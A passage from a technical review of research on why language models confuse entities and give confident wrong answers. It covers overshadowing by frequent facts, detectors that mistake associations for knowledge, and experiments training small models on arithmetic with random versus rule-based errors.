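Three quantities affect how often this happens. Relative popularity, P, is the number of statements in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller one. Relative length, L, compares the whole prompt with its distinguishing phrase:

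L = (length of shared words + length of *b*) / length of *b*.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing phrase is one word and the other six words are shared, so L is 7. The third quantity, S, is the size of the model.

To measure overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues divide the rate at which the model answers A when the prompt contains *b* by the rate at which it answers A when the prompt contains *a*, where A is correct. The result, R, is 0 if the model never confuses the two and 1 if the distinguishing phrase makes no difference. They found that R grows with the logarithm of popularity:

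R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Length and model size follow the same formula with their own constants. Multiplying P by ten always adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 has the same effect as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because R can't keep rising forever.

One of their small training sets has a popularity of 5:1 and contains six invented records, each beginning "Where was this event location?" Five describe different events, such as a composer taking up jazz, and have the answer Dubai. The sixth says that the company Majorette moved its headquarters from Paris to London and has the answer Istanbul. When asked about Majorette, a model that used the event properly would always answer "Istanbul", while one that ignored it would answer "Dubai" five times in six.

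If a model ignores the event half the time, it answers "Dubai" to the Majorette question in 1/2 × 5/6, or 42%, of cases, and to the other questions in 92%, so R is 0.45. If that rate of ignoring the event stayed the same as the imbalance grew, R would rise only slightly, to 0.48 at 10:1 and 0.50 at 100:1. But Zhang and colleagues found a steady rise up to 100:1, so their models must have ignored the distinguishing words more often as the imbalance grew. Overshadowing therefore involves more than matching the shares of two answers in the training text.

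### Tests on trained and newly trained models

Zhang and colleagues first looked for overshadowing in OLMo 7B, whose training text, Dolma, is public. They asked the model for things that met two conditions and counted mentions of the relevant categories in Dolma. When they asked for famous homosexual marriages, the model listed Barack and Michelle Obama alongside two correct couples. The more common category had 15,446 mentions and the rarer one had 4,045. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein.

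These few published examples don't give an error rate or isolate the effect of frequency. In the Einstein case, the counts were 11,365 and 7,265, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Models often mishandle negation, which may explain the model's answer better than the counts do.

In the second test, they trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which gave them full control of the frequencies and kept outside knowledge from interfering. They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1 and relative length from 1:1 to 100:1, changing one quantity at a time. R rose with the logarithm of each, and also with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so lose rare distinctions. This is compatible with the earlier finding that self-consistent errors don't become rarer as models grow,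 though random tokens are very different from trivia questions.

For the third test, they fine-tuned existing models on artificial facts about times, places, gender, logic and other subjects, including the Dubai records. They predicted the error rates using the formula they had fitted to the random-token models. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, or about four percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

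In the fine-tuning experiments, however, the rarer fact apparently appeared in only one statement in each set. Zhang and colleagues list 1,980 examples for each task, which is exactly the total for ten sets at each of the six ratios with one rare statement per set. The formula treats 100 statements against 1 the same as 10,000 against 100, but a model has far more opportunity to learn a fact from 100 statements than from one. Many real entity confusions involve facts that appear on dozens of pages, and these experiments don't establish how strongly a more common fact would overshadow them.

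The effect of length is easier to check in a finished model, because the tester can change the prompt. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that a dead cat put into Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened. When a longer description of the box listed the dead cat among its contents, GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the usual version of the thought experiment. This is again a single example.

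If overshadowing only hides the right answer, changing how the software chooses tokens should recover it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method called CoDA, which removes one word at a time from the prompt to find a word that has too little influence on the model's answer. It then favours answers whose probability depends on that word. Suppose a user asks for an African machine-learning researcher, and the model gives the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio a probability of 40% and a correct name 10%. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 50% and 1%. The word raises the correct name's probability tenfold and slightly lowers Bengio's, so CoDA chooses the correct name.

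On the random-token test, CoDA raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 21% to 47%, so in many cases the model had learned the right answer but ranked it too low. Asking the model to pick the most consistent of several sampled answers reduced accuracy to 16%. Resampling tends to repeat the dominant answer, so voting among the samples reinforces the mistake.

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, looked for the same competition inside the model. At each layer, they compared the activations at the answer position with the vectors the model uses to score every word in its vocabulary. The closest words indicate which answer the model is moving toward. In one example, the prompt made clear that "bank" meant a river bank. The closest words still concerned rivers at layer 15 of a small Qwen3 model, but by layers 23 and 27 they concerned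 money, and the model gave the financial meaning.

They also traced the question about Elon Ganor. In the final layer, words associated with Musk dominated, and Musk's name was far more probable than Ganor's. Across a larger set of prompts, a score based on how well the final layer's words fitted the context correlated at −0.86 with the error rate. This correlation is less informative than it seems, because comparing the final activations with the vocabulary is almost exactly how the model calculates its answer. The gradual change across layers in the "bank" example is better evidence, since it suggests that the model processed the clue correctly before the more common meaning became dominant.

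### Popular wrong answers to real questions

If common facts often displace rare ones outside the laboratory, a model's wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (*Popular but Wrong*, 2025) tested this with roughly 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

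About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) were more popular than the right ones, depending on the type of question. Between 20% and 40% appeared more often with the subject than the right ones did. Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular or more closely associated with the question than the right ones. The table compares the typical popularity of ChatGPT's wrong and right answers, and gives the two shares for five open models.

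| Question | Median popularity of the right answer (ChatGPT's errors) | Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | Wrong answer more popular (open models) | Wrong answer appears more often with the subject (open models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 | 69–79% | 33–47% |

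A share of 40% to 70% isn't clearly above chance. If the wrong answer were another director picked at random from the same list, it would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The open models' results for films and songs are close to that. ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically much more obscure than the right ones. The co-occurrence figures are weaker still, since the open models' wrong directors and performers seldom appeared with the film or song more often than the right ones did.

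The birthplace questions are the exception, because their wrong answers were much better known. The wrong answers were also more repetitive. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong directors. The model apparently named big cities when it lacked the answer. That is a reasonable guess, because more players come from big cities, and it doesn't require mixing up two players.

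Models rarely give a wrong answer that often appears beside the subject, but when they do, they tend to give it confidently. Ni and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens and calculated its correlation with how often the answer and subject appear together, after allowing for the popularity of each. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. For the open models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and it did not weaken with size among the Qwen2.5 models. The relationship disappeared on the birthplace questions, perhaps because players and their home towns are rarely mentioned together.

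Co-occurrence can also help catch errors, because correct answers usually co-occur with the subject more often than wrong ones. Adding the co-occurrence count to a confidence-based detector raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. However, the improvement comes from wrong answers weakly associated with the subject, and such a detector would be most likely to miss wrong answers strongly associated with it.

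Ni and colleagues call their findings correlational, and they used Wikipedia as a substitute for training text they couldn't see. Their results support the idea that association makes wrong answers look certain, but give much less support to the idea that it causes most wrong answers.

### Why detectors mistake an association for knowledge

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a strongly associated wrong answer. The researchers asked a model which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

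Wang and colleagues measured association by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both terms by the number that mention either. The score for "computer scientist" was about eight times as high with the ACM (0.0785) as with the Academy (0.0099). They conclude that the model relied on a general link between computer scientists and the ACM. But Adve's name also had a higher score with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002), so the model may instead have relied on something it had learned about her.

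To study the effect under controlled conditions, they invented 20,000 people with birthplaces, universities, employers and other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A setting called ρ controlled the strength of the link. At ρ = 0.9, a person had the attribute linked to their surname 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. At ρ = 0, surnames were unrelated to attributes.

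Wang and colleagues then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of 2,000 new people, made by changing the middle names. The detectors had to separate answers the model had learned from answers it had made up. Some did this well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ increased. This happened both to detectors based on token probabilities and to probes trained on the activations.

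Resampling wouldn't help either. Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces and ρ is 0.9. For a person it has never encountered, a well-trained model gives the city linked to the surname a probability of about 90% and divides the rest among the other 99. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the leading city's share to 99.99%, so 15 samples would all agree in about 99.8% of trials, and the answer would look just like a memorised fact. At ρ = 0, every city would have a probability of 1%, and the samples would almost never all agree.

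Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simplified mathematical model. In part of the data, 99% of the labels are +1 and 1% are −1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A method that generalises well learns this average and outputs about 0.98 for new cases of the same type, including the rare ones whose true label is −1. A detector that flags outputs below a threshold will miss these errors if the threshold is under 0.98. A method that only memorised its training data would output nearly zero for new cases, which would be easy to detect, but it couldn't answer new questions. The proof covers a statistical method called kernel regression and very wide neural networks, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

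In both the proof and the surname experiment, the confident guess is usually a good one. If a real newcomer had a surname linked to a city at ρ = 0.9, guessing that city would be right about nine times in ten. The experiment counted this guess as an error only because the new people were fictitious and had no birthplace. The detectors therefore failed to tell recall from a well-founded guess. This is a problem when a user needs a fact about an individual, but the experiment doesn't show that such guesses are usually false.

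Wang and colleagues studied real mistakes by deployed models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and divided the questions into five groups by how strongly the model's answer was associated with the question. When the association was stronger, the models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts. For the two open models, most detectors did barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations. Correct answers also tend to have strong associations, which may explain some of the increase in confidence but wouldn't explain why the detectors got worse.

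Training a model to decline questions it can't answer did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As the surname link grew stronger (higher ρ), the models declined fewer questions about unfamiliar people and more about people they had learned about. Larger models did no better. When the link is strong, unfamiliar people resemble familiar ones too closely for the model to learn to tell them apart.

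### Knowing each fact and choosing the wrong person

A tester can find out whether a model has the knowledge it fails to use by asking for each fact separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called ScientistQA. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. The model has to choose between the two names. Other questions check whether it has learned the facts about each candidate.

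Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, tested without web access, had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even when they had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Ignorance doesn't fully explain those errors, and more documents about the right scientist might not prevent them.

When a model has to choose whether a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, the mention of relativity can lead it to choose Einstein, even though the description excludes him. Hu and colleagues found similar mistakes in everyday decisions. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to get there. On 500 such problems, the error rate was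 3.6% for Gemini and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain such errors. It states that the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least about as high as the ratio of the two associations' frequencies in the training text. But the proof assumes that, once the prompt names the two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative plausibility. This comes close to assuming that the decisive fact doesn't affect the model's answer, which is what needs explaining. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the two candidates are discussed together in the training text. It must usually fail for the best configuration, which answered 97.5% of the questions correctly.

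A follow-up paper, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence about frequency. It begins with a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model linked the label more strongly with Clapton, even though both men recorded for it.

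To test whether frequency causes such preferences, they invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one. They then continued training three existing models on text that linked a shared fact to one person more often than to the other, and measured how far the fact shifted each model's preference toward that person. The table gives the average shift in log-probability per token of the answer.

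| Model | Equal exposure | Half of the maximum imbalance | Maximum imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

The preference grew with the imbalance in all three models. Since Tong and colleagues changed only the exposure, this is causal evidence that repetition can make a model associate a shared fact with one person. The effect varied greatly in size, though. If the logarithms are natural, the largest shift changes the odds by about 7% per token for Llama 3.2 and about 76% for Ministral 3. A 7% shift would change the answer only when the two candidates were already almost equally likely.

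Strong associations can also lead to right answers. When Tong and colleagues blanked out a keyword in the ScientistQA questions, the model's preference between the candidates changed by 0.45 on average for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. The two groups differed more in how the keywords interacted. Pairs pulled toward opposite candidates in 19% of cases for wrong answers and 14% for right ones.

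A detector based on this removes the most influential keyword from the question and runs it through the model again. Removing a misleading word often corrects a wrong answer, while removing a useful word from a question the model had answered correctly tends to leave it with no clear answer. On questions where the model had shown it could recall the facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91.

### Frequency and invented medical codes

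In a study of medical records, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between frequency and error. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the medical terms in 68 hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue that gives each medical concept its own number. When they marked the terms in advance, between 14% and 19% of the models' codes did not exist in the current US edition.

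Models invented codes only slightly more often for rarer concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its rate of invented codes was −0.039, which was statistically significant but accounted for about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the exact wording in the record had a correlation of −0.006, which was indistinguishable from zero. The terms that produced the most invented codes were mainly short abbreviations, many of them for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

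This is good evidence against a general rule that models make more mistakes about rarer things, but it has little bearing on overshadowing. Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 other discharge summaries, not in the models' training text. A blood test can appear in almost every hospital record while its SNOMED number appears on very few web pages. A model needs to have seen that number to reproduce it. They also measured how common each concept was, but overshadowing depends on how common it is relative to a competitor with similar wording.

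The errors closest to entity confusion are real codes assigned to the wrong concept. Judging by the published accuracy figures, these were more common than invented codes, which aren't a confusion between two concepts. Most of the invalid codes failed a check on their last digit, so they could never have belonged to any concept.

| Model, with terms marked in advance | Right code | Code that doesn't exist | Real code for something else |
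|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The correlations don't cover the last column, but researchers could use the same data to test whether the wrong codes belong to more common concepts than the right ones. Some of those errors may be matters of judgment, such as choosing a slightly broader concept. The answer key came partly from an automatic coding system, and Born and colleagues work for the company that sells a system they compare with the language models. They acknowledge that the key favours their product. This bias matters more for the accuracy figures than for the count of nonexistent codes.

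### Two people mixed up in search results

A model can also confuse two people because of the documents it receives with a question, regardless of what it learned in training. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, draw on web pages found by the search. One summary falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac said it had used articles about another man with the same surname. He sued Google but discontinued the claim on 29 July 2026, CBC News reported, so the case produced no judgment on how the mistake arose.

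If that account is right, the error ran in the opposite direction from the one in the Ganor question, where the name of the far better-known Musk displaced Ganor's. MacIsaac is a well-known musician, yet the summary gave him a property from articles about someone else, which overshadowing by a more famous person can't explain. The cause could be a search that matched the surname and a model that failed to separate the two men, even if the model's training text never connected MacIsaac with a crime. Models often switch from correct answers to wrong ones after receiving an outdated document, and an article about a person with a similar name could have the same effect.

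The two causes need different corrections. An association learned in training persists until the developer changes the model, though a better prompt or decoding method may avoid the error. An error from retrieved pages can recur for every user while the search returns the same pages, and can disappear once it returns different ones. To tell the causes apart, a tester could ask the model about the person with search turned off, then supply the retrieved articles one at a time. If the false claim appears only when the model receives an article about the other man, the model has misread its sources and did not already hold a false belief.

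## Models trained on contradictory arithmetic

In web text, an error's frequency is hard to separate from its consistency, because a mistake copied by a thousand websites is both common and the same everywhere. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, separated the two by training small language models from scratch on artificial mathematics problems, some with wrong solutions. The revised paper, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, adds controls that overturned several of the original conclusions, so summaries of the first version can be misleading.

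### Random slips and a single false rule

A program generated problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. In the correct solution, the bracket expands to 6x + 15 and the answer is 2x + 15.

In the random condition, the wrong solution contains an unpredictable slip that varies between problems, such as 2x + 11 in the last step. In the coherent condition, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem follow the same false rule. One rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. Under that rule, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5. A model that learned this rule could predict the wrong answer to a problem it had never seen.

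Right and wrong solutions are equally common in both conditions, so if a model favours the right answer in only one, the cause must be the kind of error rather than its frequency. The main experiments used models with GPT-2's general design but only 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

Pair accuracy is a simple measure of a model's preference for right solutions. It compares the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution, and counts how often the right one is more probable. It overstates the model's preference when errors can take many forms.

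Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong answers. A model that exactly matches its training text gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100%. Yet the model has no preference for truth and would be wrong half the time at temperature 1. Even a model that gave the right answer only 20% and each wrong answer 8% would have perfect pair accuracy.

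A false rule produces only one wrong answer to each problem, so a model with no preference between the correct and false answers gives each a 50% probability, and its pair accuracy is about 50%. Pair accuracy would therefore differ greatly between random and coherent errors even if the models had no preference in either condition.

The revised paper instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error program could have produced:

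share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ)).

In the two examples above, the shares are 50% and 20%. When right and wrong solutions are equally common, a share of 50% means the model follows their frequencies. The formula requires a list of every possible wrong answer, which is feasible for artificial problems but rarely for ordinary text.

### A small preference against random errors

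The table shows results for the main corpus and a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution. The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong answers have the same length.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, false rule, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
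| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.5% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 49.9% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 49.7% |

On the main corpus, only the 86-million-parameter models preferred the right answer to random errors, with a share of 59.0%. Judged by pair accuracy alone, models of every size would have seemed to have a strong preference. On the second corpus, models with 12 million or more parameters showed the preference, so only the 86-million-parameter models showed it on both.

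The smaller models can have low shares without preferring falsehood, because a model that has not learned the algebra spreads probability over wrong answers whatever its training text contains. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without false solutions. The right answer's share was 99.7% in the largest of these models but 64.1% in the smallest, so the measure can miss a weak preference in a small model.

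The models showed no clear preference for the right answer over the one given by a false rule. With answer length controlled, they preferred the right answer between 46.7% and 49.3% of the time on the main corpus and close to 50% on the second. Length matters because the false rules gave slightly shorter answers, and a model usually gives shorter answers a higher probability because it multiplies the probabilities of successive characters.

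The type of error made more difference when the models wrote their own solutions. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with false rules. They solved none of the multi-step arithmetic, one of the four problem types. Part of this gap could come from random errors splitting their probability among many wrong answers. If the right answer has a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers have 5% each, greedy decoding produces the right answer, even though its probability is no higher than its share of the training text.

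Krestnikov also trained models on two or four different random errors for every right solution. With four errors, a model that followed the frequencies would give the right answer 20% of the probability. The trained models gave it 36%, or 31% on problems with answers of equal length. The preference for right solutions therefore persisted when they were outnumbered, but most of the probability still went to wrong answers.

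### When the false statements are in the majority

Frequency had a much larger effect than the nine-point preference against random errors. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% when 70% of the solutions followed the false rule, and to 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. But these runs used only the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters.

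The 72% is the share of problems on which the small models preferred the false answer, not the probability they assigned to it. A model that matched a 60/40 split exactly would assign the false answer a probability of 60% on every problem, so it would always prefer that answer. The small models preferred it on most problems but not all.

A model can still learn the right answers when most of the statements it is trained on are false, if the false statements disagree with each other. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and simulated sources that each stated some of them correctly and replaced the rest with randomly chosen errors of their own. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs from these sources. With 100 sources that each stated only about 20% of the facts correctly, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly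 under greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding took the most common answer, which was the right one because it was the only answer on which many sources agreed. *Transcendence* (2024) had described sampling at low temperature as a majority vote among the sources, though the chosen answer needs only more votes than any other. At temperature 1, the accuracy of the models that Abreu and colleagues trained stayed close to that of the individual sources, so the models had not become more confident in the right answer than the sources justified.

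Roughly 80% of the statements were false both in this experiment and in the 20/80 test with a false rule. The model usually gave the right answer in this experiment, but in the 20/80 test it preferred the false answer in nine pairs out of ten. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect both results from a model that favors the most common answer.

### False rules that a model can learn

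A false rule differs from random slips in that it produces fewer different wrong answers to each problem, and a model can predict which one will appear. To isolate predictability, Krestnikov scored several kinds of error against the same list of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers per problem. These experiments tested larger models with the Qwen3 architecture on problems that were not in the training text.

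In the "learnable" condition, the false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus a number from a fixed table of ten, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied. If the entry for 7 is 4, then 12 × 7 becomes 88 instead of 84, and 15 × 7 becomes 109 instead of 105. A model can learn this pattern and predict the false answer to a new problem.

The table gives the right answer's share, with answer length controlled. A share of about 50% again means that the model follows the frequencies.

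| Training errors | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable choice from the table | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No errors | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The share was above 50% when the errors were unpredictable and below it when the model could learn to predict them. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. In another condition, the choice followed a fixed rule that used all the numbers in the problem, but no model learned it. The share was 53% to 56%, about the same as for random errors, so having a rule apparently made no difference unless the model could learn it.

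In the 474-million-parameter models, the right answer had only 43% of the probability overall, but it was still the most likely answer on average. When compared only with the false answer that the table selected, it had about 65%. Together, these figures imply that the selected false answer had roughly a quarter of the probability and other wrong answers about a third. The overall share below 50% therefore doesn't indicate a preference for the false system. It may simply reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

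Krestnikov acknowledges that the saved results can't settle this. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well. The three largest sizes had only two training runs for most conditions, and no run completed a full pass through the corpus. A 413-million-parameter GPT-2 design had a share of only 51.2% against random errors, so the small preference for truth may also depend on the model's architecture.

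### Swapped names in Wikipedia text

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names, dates and other details in half of them. In the consistent version, each item always got the same substitute from a fixed list, as if every altered page about Toshiba called it Sharp. Models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they had learned no general tendency to favour the original names.

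When the substitutes were random, the models preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. That result is uninterpretable because a typical paragraph had eight replaced items, and so an enormous number of possible false versions. A model with no preference would give each false version so little probability that the true paragraph would win almost every comparison.

The result for consistent swaps suggests how a model could learn an entity confusion from uniformly false text, whereas overshadowing needs no false statements. But the models were trained from scratch on about 20,000 paragraphs and had no other source of knowledge about the companies, people and places, so they lacked most of the evidence that would normally expose a swap. The false paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer on average, and too few pairs had equal lengths to control for this properly.

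### The exception of the simplest rule

One false rule, tested in a separate set of experiments, did less well than the others. The rule needed only a single stored number, and the models preferred the right answer at every size. They preferred it 63.0% of the time at 12 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million, with almost no difference in answer length.

This is an exception to the finding that models don't favour truth over a consistent false rule. Krestnikov says that the rule was constructed differently from those in the main experiments, but leaves open which of its properties mattered. A model can therefore still favour the truth over a simple, consistent false system when both appear equally often in its training data.

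### The withdrawn compression explanation

The first version of the paper explained the results through data compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to store text, and an answer to which the model assigns probability p then takes −log₂ p bits. Training a model to predict text better is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text better. Correct answers follow from a few compact rules, while each random error needs its own description. The paper argued that models therefore favour truth, and that this preference should grow as the false system becomes harder to describe.

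Two experiments seemed to support this. In one, the program chose at random among several false rules, and pair accuracy rose from 79% with two rules to 90% with ten. In the other, a single false rule used a table that grew from one stored number to 64. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's probability relative to the one false answer in the corpus rose from 56% to 72%.

Both increases disappeared when the measure included every possible false answer. The right answer's share fell from 48% to 39% in the first experiment and from 56% to 51% in the second. More complicated false systems had made each error less probable without making the right answer more probable. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth increases with the length of the false system's description.

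Wrong answers can be harder to compress than right ones without leading a model to disbelieve them. Suppose a problem appears once with the right answer and once with one of 16 equally likely wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50% needs 1 bit to encode it and 5 bits to encode the wrong one, or 6 bits in total. If the model raises the right answer to 80%, it needs about 0.3 and 6.3 bits, or 6.6 in total. Favouring the right answer therefore makes the whole text take up more space, and compression is best when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

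By this reasoning, the 59% share at 86 million parameters departs from a perfect fit to the training text and needs another explanation. The revised paper keeps compression as a possible interpretation but no longer presents it as something the experiments measured.

Krestnikov withdrew two other claims from the first version of the paper. One was that coherent false answers were slightly more probable than right ones, which turned out to be because the false answers were shorter. The other was that models of every size showed a preference for truth, but the smallest models show none when the measure includes all the possible errors.

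### How far the results apply to web-scale models

These experiments can show that coherent and random errors have different effects even when they are equally common, but not how large the difference is in a commercial model. The largest model tested had 3.08 billion parameters and learned only artificial mathematics, whereas web text contains many other facts that can support or contradict an error.

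Some of the pattern carries over to models already trained on ordinary text. The four models that Pham and colleagues further trained on conflicting biographies split their probability almost evenly between the two versions. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave the two answers average probabilities of 43% and 41%. Across five wordings of each question, GPT-2 XL's top answer switched between the two versions for 49% of the people described, and the other three models' top answers did so for 65% to 69%. An evenly balanced conflict therefore tends to produce an unstable answer, which would fail the rephrasing test for a stable belief.

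Unlike the artificial problems, real documents also differ in style and apparent reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conflicting biographies written in different styles. The model gave facts from newspaper-style text a higher probability than facts from novel-style text in 64% of comparisons. It gave facts from text without spelling mistakes a higher probability than facts from misspelled text in 60%.

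Li and colleagues also found that support for a source's claims about some facts can affect whether a model favours that source on others. They attributed claims to invented newspapers and added unlabelled documents that mostly supported one group of newspapers. The model then tended to favour that group's claims about people who appeared in none of the supporting documents. When both groups had equal support, the model favoured each about half the time. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had earlier trained a small model on equations from simulated sources that varied in truthfulness, and found that the model could generalise from a source's record when the truthful sources had enough in common.

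This could help a model reject an error that appears mainly in unreliable sources. It could also reinforce a mistake that many otherwise reliable websites repeat, because their agreement on other facts may make the model more likely to accept it.

### Copied mistakes and independent slips

Suppose 1,000 pages give the height of a mountain, and a model gives each figure with a probability equal to its share of those pages. The wrong pages might all copy one old value, or they might contain independent typing errors that produce many different figures, each on ten pages. The table shows both cases at temperature 0.5, which squares the ratio between any two probabilities.

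| Right pages | Wrong pages | Greedy answer | Most probable answer at temperature 0.5 | Chance that 15 samples all give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 copies of one figure | Wrong | Wrong, 69% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 60 figures, 10 pages each | Right | Right, 96% | 58% |
| 200 | 800 copies of one figure | Wrong | Wrong, 94% | 40% |
| 200 | 80 figures, 10 pages each | Right | Right, 83% | 6% |

With 800 pages giving a wrong figure, a copied figure would pass the 16-answer test for a self-consistent error in about 40% of trials, while no single typing error would come close to passing. GPT-3.5's probabilities for the height of Mount Bartle Frere are consistent with this, because the widely copied old height was much more probable than any other wrong figure.

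Copied errors differ from the coherent errors in the mathematics problems, however. A model can apply a false rule to new problems and get them wrong, but the old height of one mountain does not lead it to add 11 metres to every other mountain. Copies repeat an error about a single fact, which the model has to memorise separately. The voting argument applies to both kinds of error, but the experiments on learnable rules apply directly only to errors that follow a pattern.

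Sources can also make the same mistake independently, as when two translators misread the same Farsi word. When a fact has changed over time, the number of earlier answers may matter. If 30% of pages name a football club's current coach and the other 70% are divided equally among five former coaches, the current coach still has the most pages. If there has been only one former coach, the old name has a large majority. Models may therefore be less likely to give one outdated answer consistently for a post with many past holders than for a post with few, though the new holder would also have had less time to accumulate pages. Researchers could test this with the dated office-holder records used to study stale answers.

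A copied error may also conflict with other facts in the training text. The old height of Mount Bartle Frere conflicts with any page that puts it 18 metres above Mount Bellenden Ker. Krestnikov added checks of this general kind to problems with false rules. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 60% in the 86-million-parameter models. He did not calculate the share for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the checks made the right answers more probable or only divided the probability of the wrong ones.

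## False facts planted through many documents

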